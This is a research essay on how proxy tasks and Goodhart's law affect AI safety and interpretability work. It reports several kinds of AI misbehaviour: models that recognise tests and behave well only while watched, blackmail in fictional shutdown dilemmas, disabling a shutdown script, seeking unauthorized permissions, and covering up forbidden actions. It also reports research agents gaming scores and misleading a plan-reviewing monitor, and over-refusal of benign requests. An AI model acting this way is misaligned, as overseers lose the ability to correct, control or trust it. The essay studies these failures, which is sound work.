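Each term is called a feature. There are many more features than neurons, but nearly all the strengths are zero for any given text. In the basic version, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

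(reconstruction error)² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|)

The reconstruction error is the distance between the real activations and the approximation. The other term penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers hoped each feature would then stand for one concept that people could understand.

For months, Nanda's team tried to reduce the error of its autoencoders without increasing the number of active features. It succeeded, but couldn't say how useful the improvement was. Eliminating the error would be valuable, but reducing it from 20% to 15%, for example, could still leave out the most important concept. Larger autoencoders do find new concepts in what smaller ones left out. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) admits that he didn't learn much in the first half of 2024.

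The team learned more by asking what people could do with the technique. It had predicted that a detector built from a few features would work better on unfamiliar data than a linear probe, which looks for one direction in the activations, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also worked poorly for unlearning, which means making a model forget something, such as dangerous knowledge.

Autoencoders did better at finding things nobody had been looking for. Researchers studying why models make up facts found features that seemed to show whether a model recognised a person or place. When they changed the strength of these features, the model invented answers about things it didn't know, or replied "I don't know" to easy questions. Nanda concludes that autoencoders are good for suggesting what might be happening inside a model, but that simpler methods are better once you know which concept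 you want to detect or change. The team therefore moved most of its effort elsewhere.

This is good evidence that the reconstruction score was a bad proxy. It is weaker evidence that proxy tasks speed up research in general, because it is one team's account of its own mistakes, with no second team taking the other approach for comparison. The score did give the team fast, exact feedback, but nobody knew how a better score would affect the final aim.

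### Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic, another AI company. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested the model for misalignment, which here means harmful behaviour such as blackmail. According to Google DeepMind, the measured rate unexpectedly fell to 0%. Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

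Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to suppress this recognition. The method starts with a pair of prompts, one telling the model that it is in a test and the other that it is talking to a real user. Subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for the other gives a direction v that roughly represents "this is a test". While the model works on a new problem, the researchers then change its activations a to

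a − kv

where k is a number that controls the strength of the change. Researchers call this steering. With the recognition partly suppressed, Sonnet misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

The 8% comes from artificial tests, so it doesn't estimate how often Sonnet would misbehave in ordinary use. The rate could be higher if Sonnet didn't recognise the tests at all, because the method only partly suppressed that recognition. It could also be lower, because the direction v might contain something related to bad behaviour as well as to tests, and subtracting it could then cause the misbehaviour. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened, but considers it an important possibility to check. The direction might also represent "this is fiction" more than "this is a test".

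Anthropic's researchers needed to judge a direction by how well it suppressed Sonnet's recognition that it was in a test, without considering the misalignment rate. Several directions stopped Sonnet from mentioning the test but didn't lead to more blackmail. If the researchers had chosen whichever direction produced the most blackmail, they might have found a way to cause bad behaviour instead of a way to reveal it.

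The case supports the team's view that simple methods can be enough. Researchers had put far more work into autoencoders, but these didn't beat a direction that came from a single pair of prompts. The case also shows why researchers may have to wait for a good proxy task, because hardly any model before 2025 recognised tests in this way.

### Two weeks of curiosity

The team also runs exploratory projects that don't start with a task. Researchers follow their curiosity in a promising setting, such as models that reason at length before they answer. They agree in advance how long to explore, and try to get a good sign within two weeks of whether a direction is working. Every few days they ask what the main idea is. At the end they look for a task that would show whether their idea is true and useful, preferably with help from someone outside the project. If they can't find one, they should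 change their approach or drop the project. They may extend the exploration once, again with a fixed end.

A proxy task can be to test a prediction that might turn out wrong. One group compared a model trained to reason with the "base" model it came from. The two differed mostly at the beginning of certain sentences, such as those starting with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to reconsider. The base model could continue fairly well from "Wait", but was bad at producing it at the right time. This suggested that the base model would do much better with help on timing alone. The group let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to determine when to go back, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

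Lindsey is more wary of proxy tasks. He told Nanda's team that he finds them useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. The Sonnet result, the best-known example of a proxy task, began when his team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. They hadn't started with a proxy task.

Another project, which Lindsey supervised, began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" is, meaning the character a chatbot plays. The researchers tried things for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent the character. They could then test whether strengthening it made the model harder to trick into breaking its rules. Google DeepMind accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had looked for proxy tasks from the start.

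It attributes the success of Lindsey's team to good judgement and early access to new models, where there is a lot to discover, and doesn't expect most readers to have these advantages. That is plausible, but researchers can't easily tell in advance whether their own judgement is good enough to ignore the two-week rule. They can at least treat the deadline as a point at which to decide, which the team says is an acceptable way to use it.

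### Breakthroughs without a plan

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to the whole way of choosing projects. In a comment on the announcement, he wrote that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will change the world. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do this, and then trying before they had invented their theories. A rule that work should pay off within about ten years would have made it harder still. In his view, important science often comes from open-ended curiosity, and people who keep asking about their impact are less likely to produce it.

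Google DeepMind expected this objection and says it might be true. It wants some of the field to follow curiosity alone, though its members disagree about how many people should. But it thinks researchers already do too much curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it, so the next researcher should probably move away from it.

Ngo's examples are less convincing than they look, because Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded. To know whether curiosity is a good strategy, we would also have to count the people who spent decades on ideas that led nowhere. But he is right that requiring scientists to show a route to impact in advance would have excluded some of the best science.

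His deeper worry is that proxy tasks will pull safety researchers away from science that explains something fundamental about intelligence. He distinguishes this science from engineering that makes models somewhat safer and from work that mainly helps persuade politicians and company leaders. He wants more of the science, partly because people would know in advance that a solution based on it would work. A project to stop models from acting differently in tests could help make models safer, but it could also drift into producing evidence to convince politicians.

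Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from marginal improvements. He later adopted Ngo's word "engineering", but pointed out that it then covers much of what most people call science. He thinks several current methods, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody can be sure beforehand that they will.

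Shah added an argument about probability. He thinks the chance of success in a complicated situation usually follows an S-shaped curve as conditions improve, such as

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

where x stands for everything that affects the outcome. If x is 0, the chance of success is 50%, and an improvement of 0.4 raises it to about 60%. If the chance is only 1%, the same improvement raises it to about 1.5%. Ngo puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 50%. Shah found it odd that someone could be this hopeful and also think engineering does almost nothing, because near the middle of the curve many different improvements should help.

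Ngo is confident only about interpretability and "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of how intelligent systems make decisions. He isn't sure whether most other safety work helps or harms. Shah accepts that such work could do harm, but says this is true of almost any action, including giving to a malaria charity, and he expects the total effect to be clearly positive.

This is the problem of cluelessness again, and a proxy task can't solve it. A team may learn that its monitoring method works without learning whether the method will make companies overconfident. Ngo's preferred work has the same problem. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity also helped create the AI people now worry about. Ngo replied that early researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that the field put this aside when it began to chase measurable scores. He admitted that it is easy to make history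 fit such a theory.

### Gao's case for full understanding

Four days after the DeepMind announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI used *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* to defend the original goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. He was giving his own opinion, not OpenAI's. He compares this understanding to using a debugger, which shows programmers what a program is doing at each step. Programmers who have been adding messages to their code and guessing from the output often discover, once they use a debugger, that several of their assumptions were wrong. Similarly, a model may act the same way whether it is honest or scheming, and researchers may have to look inside it to tell which.

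Gao mainly argues that AGI will probably look very different from current models. If nobody knows why a safety method works, nobody can say when it will stop working. People who understand the method are more likely to see which changes would break it. He thinks many pragmatic methods will definitely fail at some point, and that their supporters are hoping they last long enough.

He doesn't ask anyone to work without feedback, which he calls "essential for the health of a field". He proposes two kinds of measurement:

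- For feature quality, researchers write an explanation of when a feature becomes active. They use only the explanation to predict the activations, put the predictions in place of the real values, and check whether the model still performs as well.
- For circuit faithfulness, they identify a circuit, the small part of the model that they think produces a certain behaviour. They disable everything else and check whether the behaviour survives.

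Researchers have made progress in explaining behaviours with smaller circuits. A 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour used more than two dozen components of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao and his colleagues explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Their check is also slightly stricter, because they replace the disabled parts with averages from all the training text instead of text chosen for the task.

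As Gao says, the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models that were easier to understand, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one. The method also can't scale to the most advanced models. He hopes researchers can first fully understand a model like GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, and use what they learn to do the same for GPT-2. Every existing technique still scores exactly zero on the strictest measures he and others can think of, so for now they have to use weaker measures.

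One reader thought full understanding was unattainable because a large model contains more detail than any person could hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model changed the answer. The same reader liked most of the projects Gao described and suspected that he and Gao might not disagree much about what to do. Another reader defended Gao's goal because deeper understanding might be harder to evade than a detector. If developers train a model until a detector stops finding bad thoughts, the model may learn to hide them.

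Gao and Nanda both want nearer goals and ways to measure progress towards them, but they disagree about which measurements are most informative about future systems. Google DeepMind would judge the ambitious work by whether it helps with practical tasks, and it expects the first dangerous systems to be fairly similar to current ones if they arrive soon. It considers AGI within two to five years likely enough to prefer work that would be useful by then. Someone who expects a long wait or a very different kind of AI has more reason to favour Gao's approach.

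Understanding has sometimes become useful later. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several examples, including the discovery of "induction heads", parts of a model that continue patterns from earlier in a text. That discovery led to better designs for another kind of AI model. But most of the examples are improvements in what AI can do, which a safety researcher might not count as progress.

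### What happened in 2026

The pragmatic approach became more common in the following year. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) had estimated that only 30 to 60 people were working on it full time. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which had mainly pursued full understanding, announced a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, but has kept some basic research on how models think and generalise.

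One reason was that Anthropic needed to explain incidents in which its models had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and had tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. This shows that people wanted interpretability for practical work, but not that the pragmatic approach would have produced more than Gao's with the same staff and time.

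The results on individual models are mixed. According to *The Story So Far*, when Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model than Sonnet 4.5, a probe found signs 8% to 17% of the time that the model recognised its tests. Suppressing this recognition modestly increased some kinds of bad behaviour, such as complying with harmful instructions, but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Perhaps Mythos was less inclined to deceive people, or the method removed only a little of the recognition. Anthropic also wrote tests that were harder to recognise, which may be the better solution.

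Sparse autoencoders proved useful in much the way Nanda's team had described. Anthropic used them to investigate why Mythos sometimes tried to gain permissions it shouldn't have, and found features related to security risks and to persisting after failure. Blocking the security-risk features made the model more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise unsafe actions. Anthropic researchers were still developing the technique in June 2026, when Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) described autoencoders in *Circuits Updates* as a valuable tool.

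A newer technique, the Jacobian lens, came out of basic research into how Claude thinks. It estimates which words a model's activations are pushing it towards saying, even if it never says them. If someone asks for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, the lens finds "France" in the model's activations before the model answers "the euro". When researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model answered as if the tower were in China. Nanda's team would accept this kind of prediction as a proxy task. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, later tested an improved lens by how reliably it revealed such intermediate steps. The work began with curiosity and then used a measurable task to improve the tool, which is close to how Lindsey prefers to work.

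Events in 2026 also supported Gao's warning that simple methods stop working. In 2025 Nanda's team had investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and saw that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish some maths problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told it clearly that shutdown came first, it always complied. But Lindsey reports that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. A method that depends on written reasoning will therefore miss more in newer models.

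Anthropic has responded by building tools that read activations directly, some of which translate them into ordinary language. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that such a translator can describe thoughts the model never had. He thinks researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the measured result.

The most practical criticism comes from *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, which mostly agrees with the DeepMind approach but asks how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking its North Star. Nanda's team does mention Goodhart's law and advises researchers to keep looking for ways their task could mislead them. Anthropic had good reason to doubt Sonnet's result because a rate of exactly 0% was too good to believe, but people might have taken a fall to 3% for ordinary progress.

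## How measurable targets mislead

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people optimise for it. Suppose a company wants its AI models to be honest and tracks its progress with a test of 500 questions. At first, models that score better are more honest. After a year of training against the test, the models answer that kind of question honestly but lie as often as before about everything else.

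The company could also waste the year even if its test keeps working. The lies that matter may come from much more capable models, for reasons unrelated to what the company fixed. It worked on honesty in today's models because it had a test for that, which is streetlighting. Testing the model on 500 new questions would show whether the company had overtrained on the old ones, but not whether it had chosen the wrong problem.

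### Four ways a proxy fails under pressure

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These mechanisms often occur together.

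The regressional variant comes from noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to play better, but the tallest candidate probably isn't the best player. Safety researchers have the same problem when they try many training methods and keep the one with the highest score. Each score M is the method's true effect G plus some luck. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, the best guess of the true effect is

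G ≈ M × var(G) / (var(G) + var(luck))

where var is the variance, a measure of how widely the values spread. If the true effects and the luck vary equally, a method that scores 10 points has, on average, a true effect of only 5.

The winning method is still the best bet, so the result is disappointing but not harmful. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that this variant is therefore beside the point, since Goodhart's law suggests that something has gone unexpectedly wrong. But the damage depends on how the errors are distributed. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), bell-curve errors only weaken a proxy, but if enormous errors are common enough, higher scores go with worse results among the top scorers.

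The more training methods a team tries, the less it can trust the top score. Suppose that one method in a thousand triggers a bug in the scoring program that adds 50 points, far more than any real improvement could. A team that tries 150 methods has a 14% chance of hitting the bug, while a team that tries 5,000 has a 99% chance. If a team does hit it, its top-scoring method will be one that triggers the bug.

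In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds in ordinary cases fails in extreme ones. A model that refuses more requests is usually safer, because the first requests it learns to refuse are mostly dangerous. If training keeps increasing refusals, the model will eventually refuse to tell a nurse the safe dose of a painkiller. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its designers planned for. Years of checking it in normal weather would not reveal the fault.

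The causal variant occurs when people change the proxy without changing whatever made it a good sign of the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a program that learns to predict human ratings may learn to reward length. A language model that learns from this program will write longer answers that are no better.

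The adversarial variant requires someone whose goals differ from those of the person setting the target. In a story that may not be true, British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. In AI safety, the model can be the adversary, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 was when it recognised its tests and behaved well in them. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treated this variant as a future problem, because the models in its experiments weren't capable enough to manipulate their scores.

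A larger test reduces noise but doesn't correct for a model that behaves well only during tests. Hidden tests help against overtraining only if the model can't distinguish them from ordinary use. So researchers who see a suspicious score have to work out what went wrong before they can fix the measure.

### Training on the test

Anthropic has described one such failure in detail. In 2025 it reported that models from several companies sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, and can use this to blackmail him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to train this behaviour out of Claude.

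Researchers first tried the obvious approach of training on dilemmas similar to those in the test. They generated about 10,000 examples in which a model could have done something unethical to achieve its goal but didn't. This reduced Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three kinds of dilemma. When the examples also showed the model reasoning about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

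Training on these dilemmas improved results on the test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a much wider range of situations. It also meant that Anthropic could no longer use the dilemmas to detect a broader problem.

Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas of this kind before releasing it. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than later models. The 0% that made Lindsey's team suspicious may therefore have resulted both from the model recognising the tests and from its training on similar ones.

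The best training data looked quite different from the test. In it, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, and the model gives a thoughtful answer. The model has nothing at stake and takes no action. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice worked as well on the test as 85 million tokens of dilemmas, and the model also did better in the audits.

The quality of the advice mattered. As a last step, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic explains how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

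In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models different documents about how they should behave, then trained both on the same examples. The models could end up with different values, so what a model learns from an example seems to depend partly on the reasons it has already learned.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that reasons carry over to new situations and examples don't, because the advice differed from the dilemmas in several ways at once, and most of the experiments used older or smaller models. In his December 2026 update on Anthropic's interpretability work, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Since this comes from the same company seven months later, the advice data is probably a good solution to one problem but not a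 general one.

### Safety scores that follow capability

A safety test can mislead people even if nobody trains on it, because it may mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues examined this by reducing dozens of language models' scores on standard capability tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, to one number per model. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across models. They then calculated how closely the ranking by that number matched the ranking on each safety test.

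If the correlation between a test's safety scores and general capability is near 1, a company can rise in the safety ranking just by building a more capable model. Many safety tests had high correlations, including TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Others did not, and more capable models got worse safety scores on a test of dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge about biological weapons. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" to describe presenting capability gains as safety progress.

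A safety test can measure something useful even if its scores correlate highly with capabilities. If more capable models are more truthful, the improvement in truthfulness is real. But it would probably have happened without any safety research, so the score is poor evidence that the research worked.

The correlations between safety and capability scores describe models from 2024, and greater capability has not always improved safety since then. For example, newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Researchers can also test whether safety improves separately from capability by training a single model and checking whether its safety scores rise while its capability scores stay the same.

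Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this on a large scale in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, with AI agents as the researchers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier research and the other agents' results, propose a training method, train the small model for about 30 minutes and receive the model's scores on three to five safety tests, without ever seeing the test questions.

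For each test, the score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method had closed:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. With two tests, closing 90% of one gap and 10% of the other gives √(0.9 × 0.1) = 30%, compared with an ordinary average of 50%. A method that leaves one test unimproved scores zero, so an agent can't score well by improving on only one test.

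An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), gives the result of the best method for each problem.

| Problem | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- |
| Reward hacking (exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants) | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% |
| Jailbreaks (helping with harmful requests in disguise) | 67% |
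| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination (claims that a given source doesn't support) | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% |

The top methods also beat the untrained model on a hidden test for all ten problems. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing did better in almost all of the automated audits and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents optimised only one test, the improvement did not carry over, so using several different tests seems to give some protection against Goodhart's law.

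General knowledge scores stayed level or rose for eight of the ten methods, and mathematics scores did so for seven, so the safety gains didn't come simply from greater capability.

### Goodhart's law in the same experiment

Even in this careful design, the winners' scores were a little too high because each winner was chosen as the best of about 150 methods, a bias Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If all 150 methods were equally good and luck moved their scores by a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner would look about 8 points better than it was. The methods surely weren't equally good, so the actual bias is probably smaller, and the hidden tests show that much of the improvement was real.

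The capability check could miss damage because it rejected a method only if the model clearly became worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Chen and colleagues report in an appendix that instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points, so every method passed. A single drop could be chance, but drops in all ten methods probably aren't. The agents had no reason to avoid damage that was too small to disqualify a method.

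Some agents also cheated. A monitoring program flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%), some for more than one kind of cheating. In 26 of them, an agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that copied the format of a test, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. Only one flagged attempt, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three for its problem, and none won.

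This is the adversarial variant that the models of 2022 seemed incapable of. The rate was low, and the monitor could read the agents' reasoning, where some openly described the cheating. An agent that tried harder to hide its cheating might not be among the 39.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and gave them up to eight hours each to propose a method. The researchers produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

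The contest was uneven because the researchers couldn't see a score and try again, while the agents tried about 150 methods. The result shows that agents are good at fast trial and error, but not that they have better ideas. In a second comparison, which is more informative about ideas, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human proposal and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so human guidance may not add much on problems that already have good tests.

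### Wentworth's streetlight

All ten problems had public tests before the agents began. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that most of his field chooses problems because they are easy to make progress on, and so neglects the ones that could decide whether humanity survives. He compares this to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

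Wentworth explains this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on how to make a model report what it knows when people can't check the answer. After a few months she understands why this is so hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI policy. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge who is right. He soon has some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. The funders can easily see that Bob is making progress on something, but not whether it makes humanity safer.

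The effect on a whole field can be large. Suppose 50 people start on an easy problem and 50 on a hard one, and each year 90% of those on the easy problem continue but only 50% of those on the hard one do. After three years, about 36 people are working on the easy problem and 6 on the hard one, even if nobody believes that the easy problem matters more.

Wentworth points out that the easy problems could still be the right ones. His model predicts that people will gather around them either way, so their doing so doesn't show that the field is making a mistake. To support that claim, he relies on earlier essays, which argue that popular approaches miss the hardest parts of the problem.

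He adds two other causes. The head of an AI company, choosing between two safety experts, will tend to prefer the one whose views let the company keep racing. Some people also turn away from a hard problem before they have seriously tried to solve it. His third newcomer, Carol, realises that a powerful AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders for a few seconds how anyone could manage without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to start, and returns to something easier. She then finds a reason why the easier work will help.

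Wentworth blames recruitment for much of this. He thinks the core problems require roughly the ability of a physics PhD, while the field has mostly recruited ordinary science students through university clubs. He would bring in more physicists and let them form a separate community.

### Streetlighting or sensible priorities

A later reviewer of Wentworth's essay argued that much of what he calls streetlighting is correctly prioritising tractable problems, meaning those where extra work can bring more progress. The reviewer agreed that companies have incentives to think alignment is easy, but said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people in a leading training programme. The reviewer also cited Leo Gao's observation that most work in many fields is poor and a few people do good work anyway. On this view, Wentworth held alignment to an unusually high standard.

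The reply about tractability can be correct even if the hard problem matters far more. Suppose solving the hard problem is worth 100, solving the easy one is worth 2, and a team has a 50% chance of solving the easy one. Working on the easy problem is then worth 1 in expectation, so the hard one is the better choice only if the team's chance of solving it is above 1%. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance here, so two careful people could make opposite choices.

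But this calculation works only if solving the easy problem is useful even when the hard one remains unsolved. Wentworth thinks of the hard problems as bottlenecks. Suppose survival requires solving both, and the chance of success is now 50% for the easy problem and 1% for the hard one, or 0.5% for both. Raising the easy problem's chance to 90% brings the total to 0.9%, while raising the hard problem's chance to just 5% brings it to 2.5%. This resembles Steinhardt's advice to begin with the step most likely to fail, and it explains why Wentworth isn't impressed by progress elsewhere. Rohin Shah has good reason to value that progress, because he thinks many separate improvements can each prevent some catastrophes.

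So part of the disagreement is about whether alignment has a bottleneck, which is hard to test. Some evidence could still show whether the field is choosing its problems well:

- **Why people leave hard problems.** If most of them resemble Alice, they have learned that the problem is hard to make progress on. If they resemble Carol, they have learned very little. Funders could ask for a written account of what people tried before they gave up.
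- **Whether anyone uses the easy results.** If Bob's work is a useful step, people working on harder problems should begin to rely on it, and it should still work on models two or three generations later.
- **How people choose between equally easy problems.** Researchers who set sensible priorities should choose the more important one. Researchers who are streetlighting would have no particular preference.
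- **Whether physicists do better.** A funder could support a group of them for several years without requiring early results, and compare its progress on the core problems with that of similar people from the usual background.

The 2026 experiments provide only a little of this evidence. Chen and colleagues showed that their methods work on larger models, but the largest had 14 billion parameters, so the result is only weak evidence about the systems that worry Wentworth. They also did not check whether the gains would persist after extensive further training.

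Another reviewer of Wentworth's essay found the description of Carol insightful but doubted that good work has to begin with the central problem. The reviewer suggested, as Ngo also argues, that people with good judgement might achieve more by following their curiosity. For them, working on an easy problem would be a mistake only if they chose it because it was easy.

### Whether AI can judge research ideas

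When a problem has no test, somebody has to judge whether a project is worth doing before there is a result to score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well AI models make this judgment for safety research.

The team used Claude Opus 4.6 to write research proposals and asked experienced researchers to rate them from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each set of proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussion and 68% afterwards, counting only opinions held with strong confidence. The team then kept only pairs of proposals whose ratings differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

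The top-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the experts in 60% of the pairs. That is about 55 of 92, compared with 46, plus or minus 5, for guessing. Part of its lead over guessing may have been luck, since it was the best of many models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models for general work. Greater capability didn't bring a better score here, which is the opposite of safetywashing.

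Baig and colleagues think future models could match the experts. Fable 5 did better, scoring 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models may have given too much weight to how well each proposal answered it. But with so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so it is hard to tell whether one model is better than another.

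These scores have other limitations. A reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that the model used little computation and couldn't search the web. The human figure of 77% is an estimate that combines ratings from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both proposals, agreement was 83%.

More fundamentally, the experts' preference is itself a proxy. Nobody carried out the projects to see which were better, so a model with better judgement than the experts would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. *TastyBench* tried to avoid this by asking models to predict how quickly research papers would gather citations. The strongest models were bad at that too, but *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of good research. Neither test can show whether a model would have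 advised Alice to continue.

### Whether automation will favour what can be scored

An automated researcher in the August study cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting computer time for training, compared with $150 for the human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an earlier experiment in which agents studied how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. In 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, the agents closed 97% of the gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers.

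At prices like these, a company can now run hundreds of automated Bobs, each producing a number every hour, which could strengthen Wentworth's selection effect. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure has no test, either because it is new or because it was too minor in earlier models for anyone to measure. Their agents also kept to familiar methods. In 98% of the attempts on sycophancy, the agents trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach close to one already in the literature.

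Cheap agents could also have the opposite effect. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field has far more promising directions than people to work on them. If agents take over the problems with clear scores, people can work on the others. Suppose a company's 100 researchers divide their time equally between scored and unscored problems. If agents then do all of the scored work, and much more of it than people did, the company can have 100 people on unscored problems instead of the equivalent of 50, even though these problems become a much smaller share of its research. A fall in the number of people working on unscored problems is therefore a better warning sign than a fall in those problems' share of all research.

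Agents may also let researchers score more things. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that agents could do a huge amount of work on better ways to evaluate research, including research that is hard to judge today. Chen and colleagues suggest building a system that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test, though this would not find failures that nobody has thought to look for.

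A company will eventually want to combine all this evidence into an overall estimate of whether its next model is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could make this estimate badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. The agents share their training and methods, so they may make the same mistakes.

Suppose ten studies all find a model safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. A company that overlooked the shared assumption would be far too confident, and an eleventh study based on it would not bring that chance below 5%.

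One commenter on the argument compared this to cockpit automation in the 1980s and 1990s. Engineers had good measurements showing that autopilots met their specifications, but they were measuring the wrong property. Some planes flew into the ground while the autopilot did exactly what its specification required. Outside experts on human behaviour had to point out that pilots could misunderstand what the automation was doing.

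People can still look for such mistakes, but the amount of material makes this difficult. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact. Each produced a couple of hundred sets of changes full of technical jargon, and researchers who looked through them often got the wrong impression. The agents often misunderstood the purpose behind a score, and sometimes cheated openly in ways that were hard to predict.

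Chen and colleagues also tried automated research on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on only about 2,400 examples raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The score came from the same kind of automated audit that had served as an independent check on the small models. But this time the agent was optimising for the audit score, so Anthropic would need a different check to find out how much of the improvement was real.

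## Milestones in practice: asteroids, nuclear warheads and AI

Audit scores for AI models are so new that nobody knows how useful they will remain over decades. Astronomers and arms-control negotiators have worked with numerical targets against catastrophic risks for much longer. AI companies now have something similar in thresholds that should trigger extra safeguards. The three fields differ greatly in how closely their measures are connected to the catastrophes they want to prevent.

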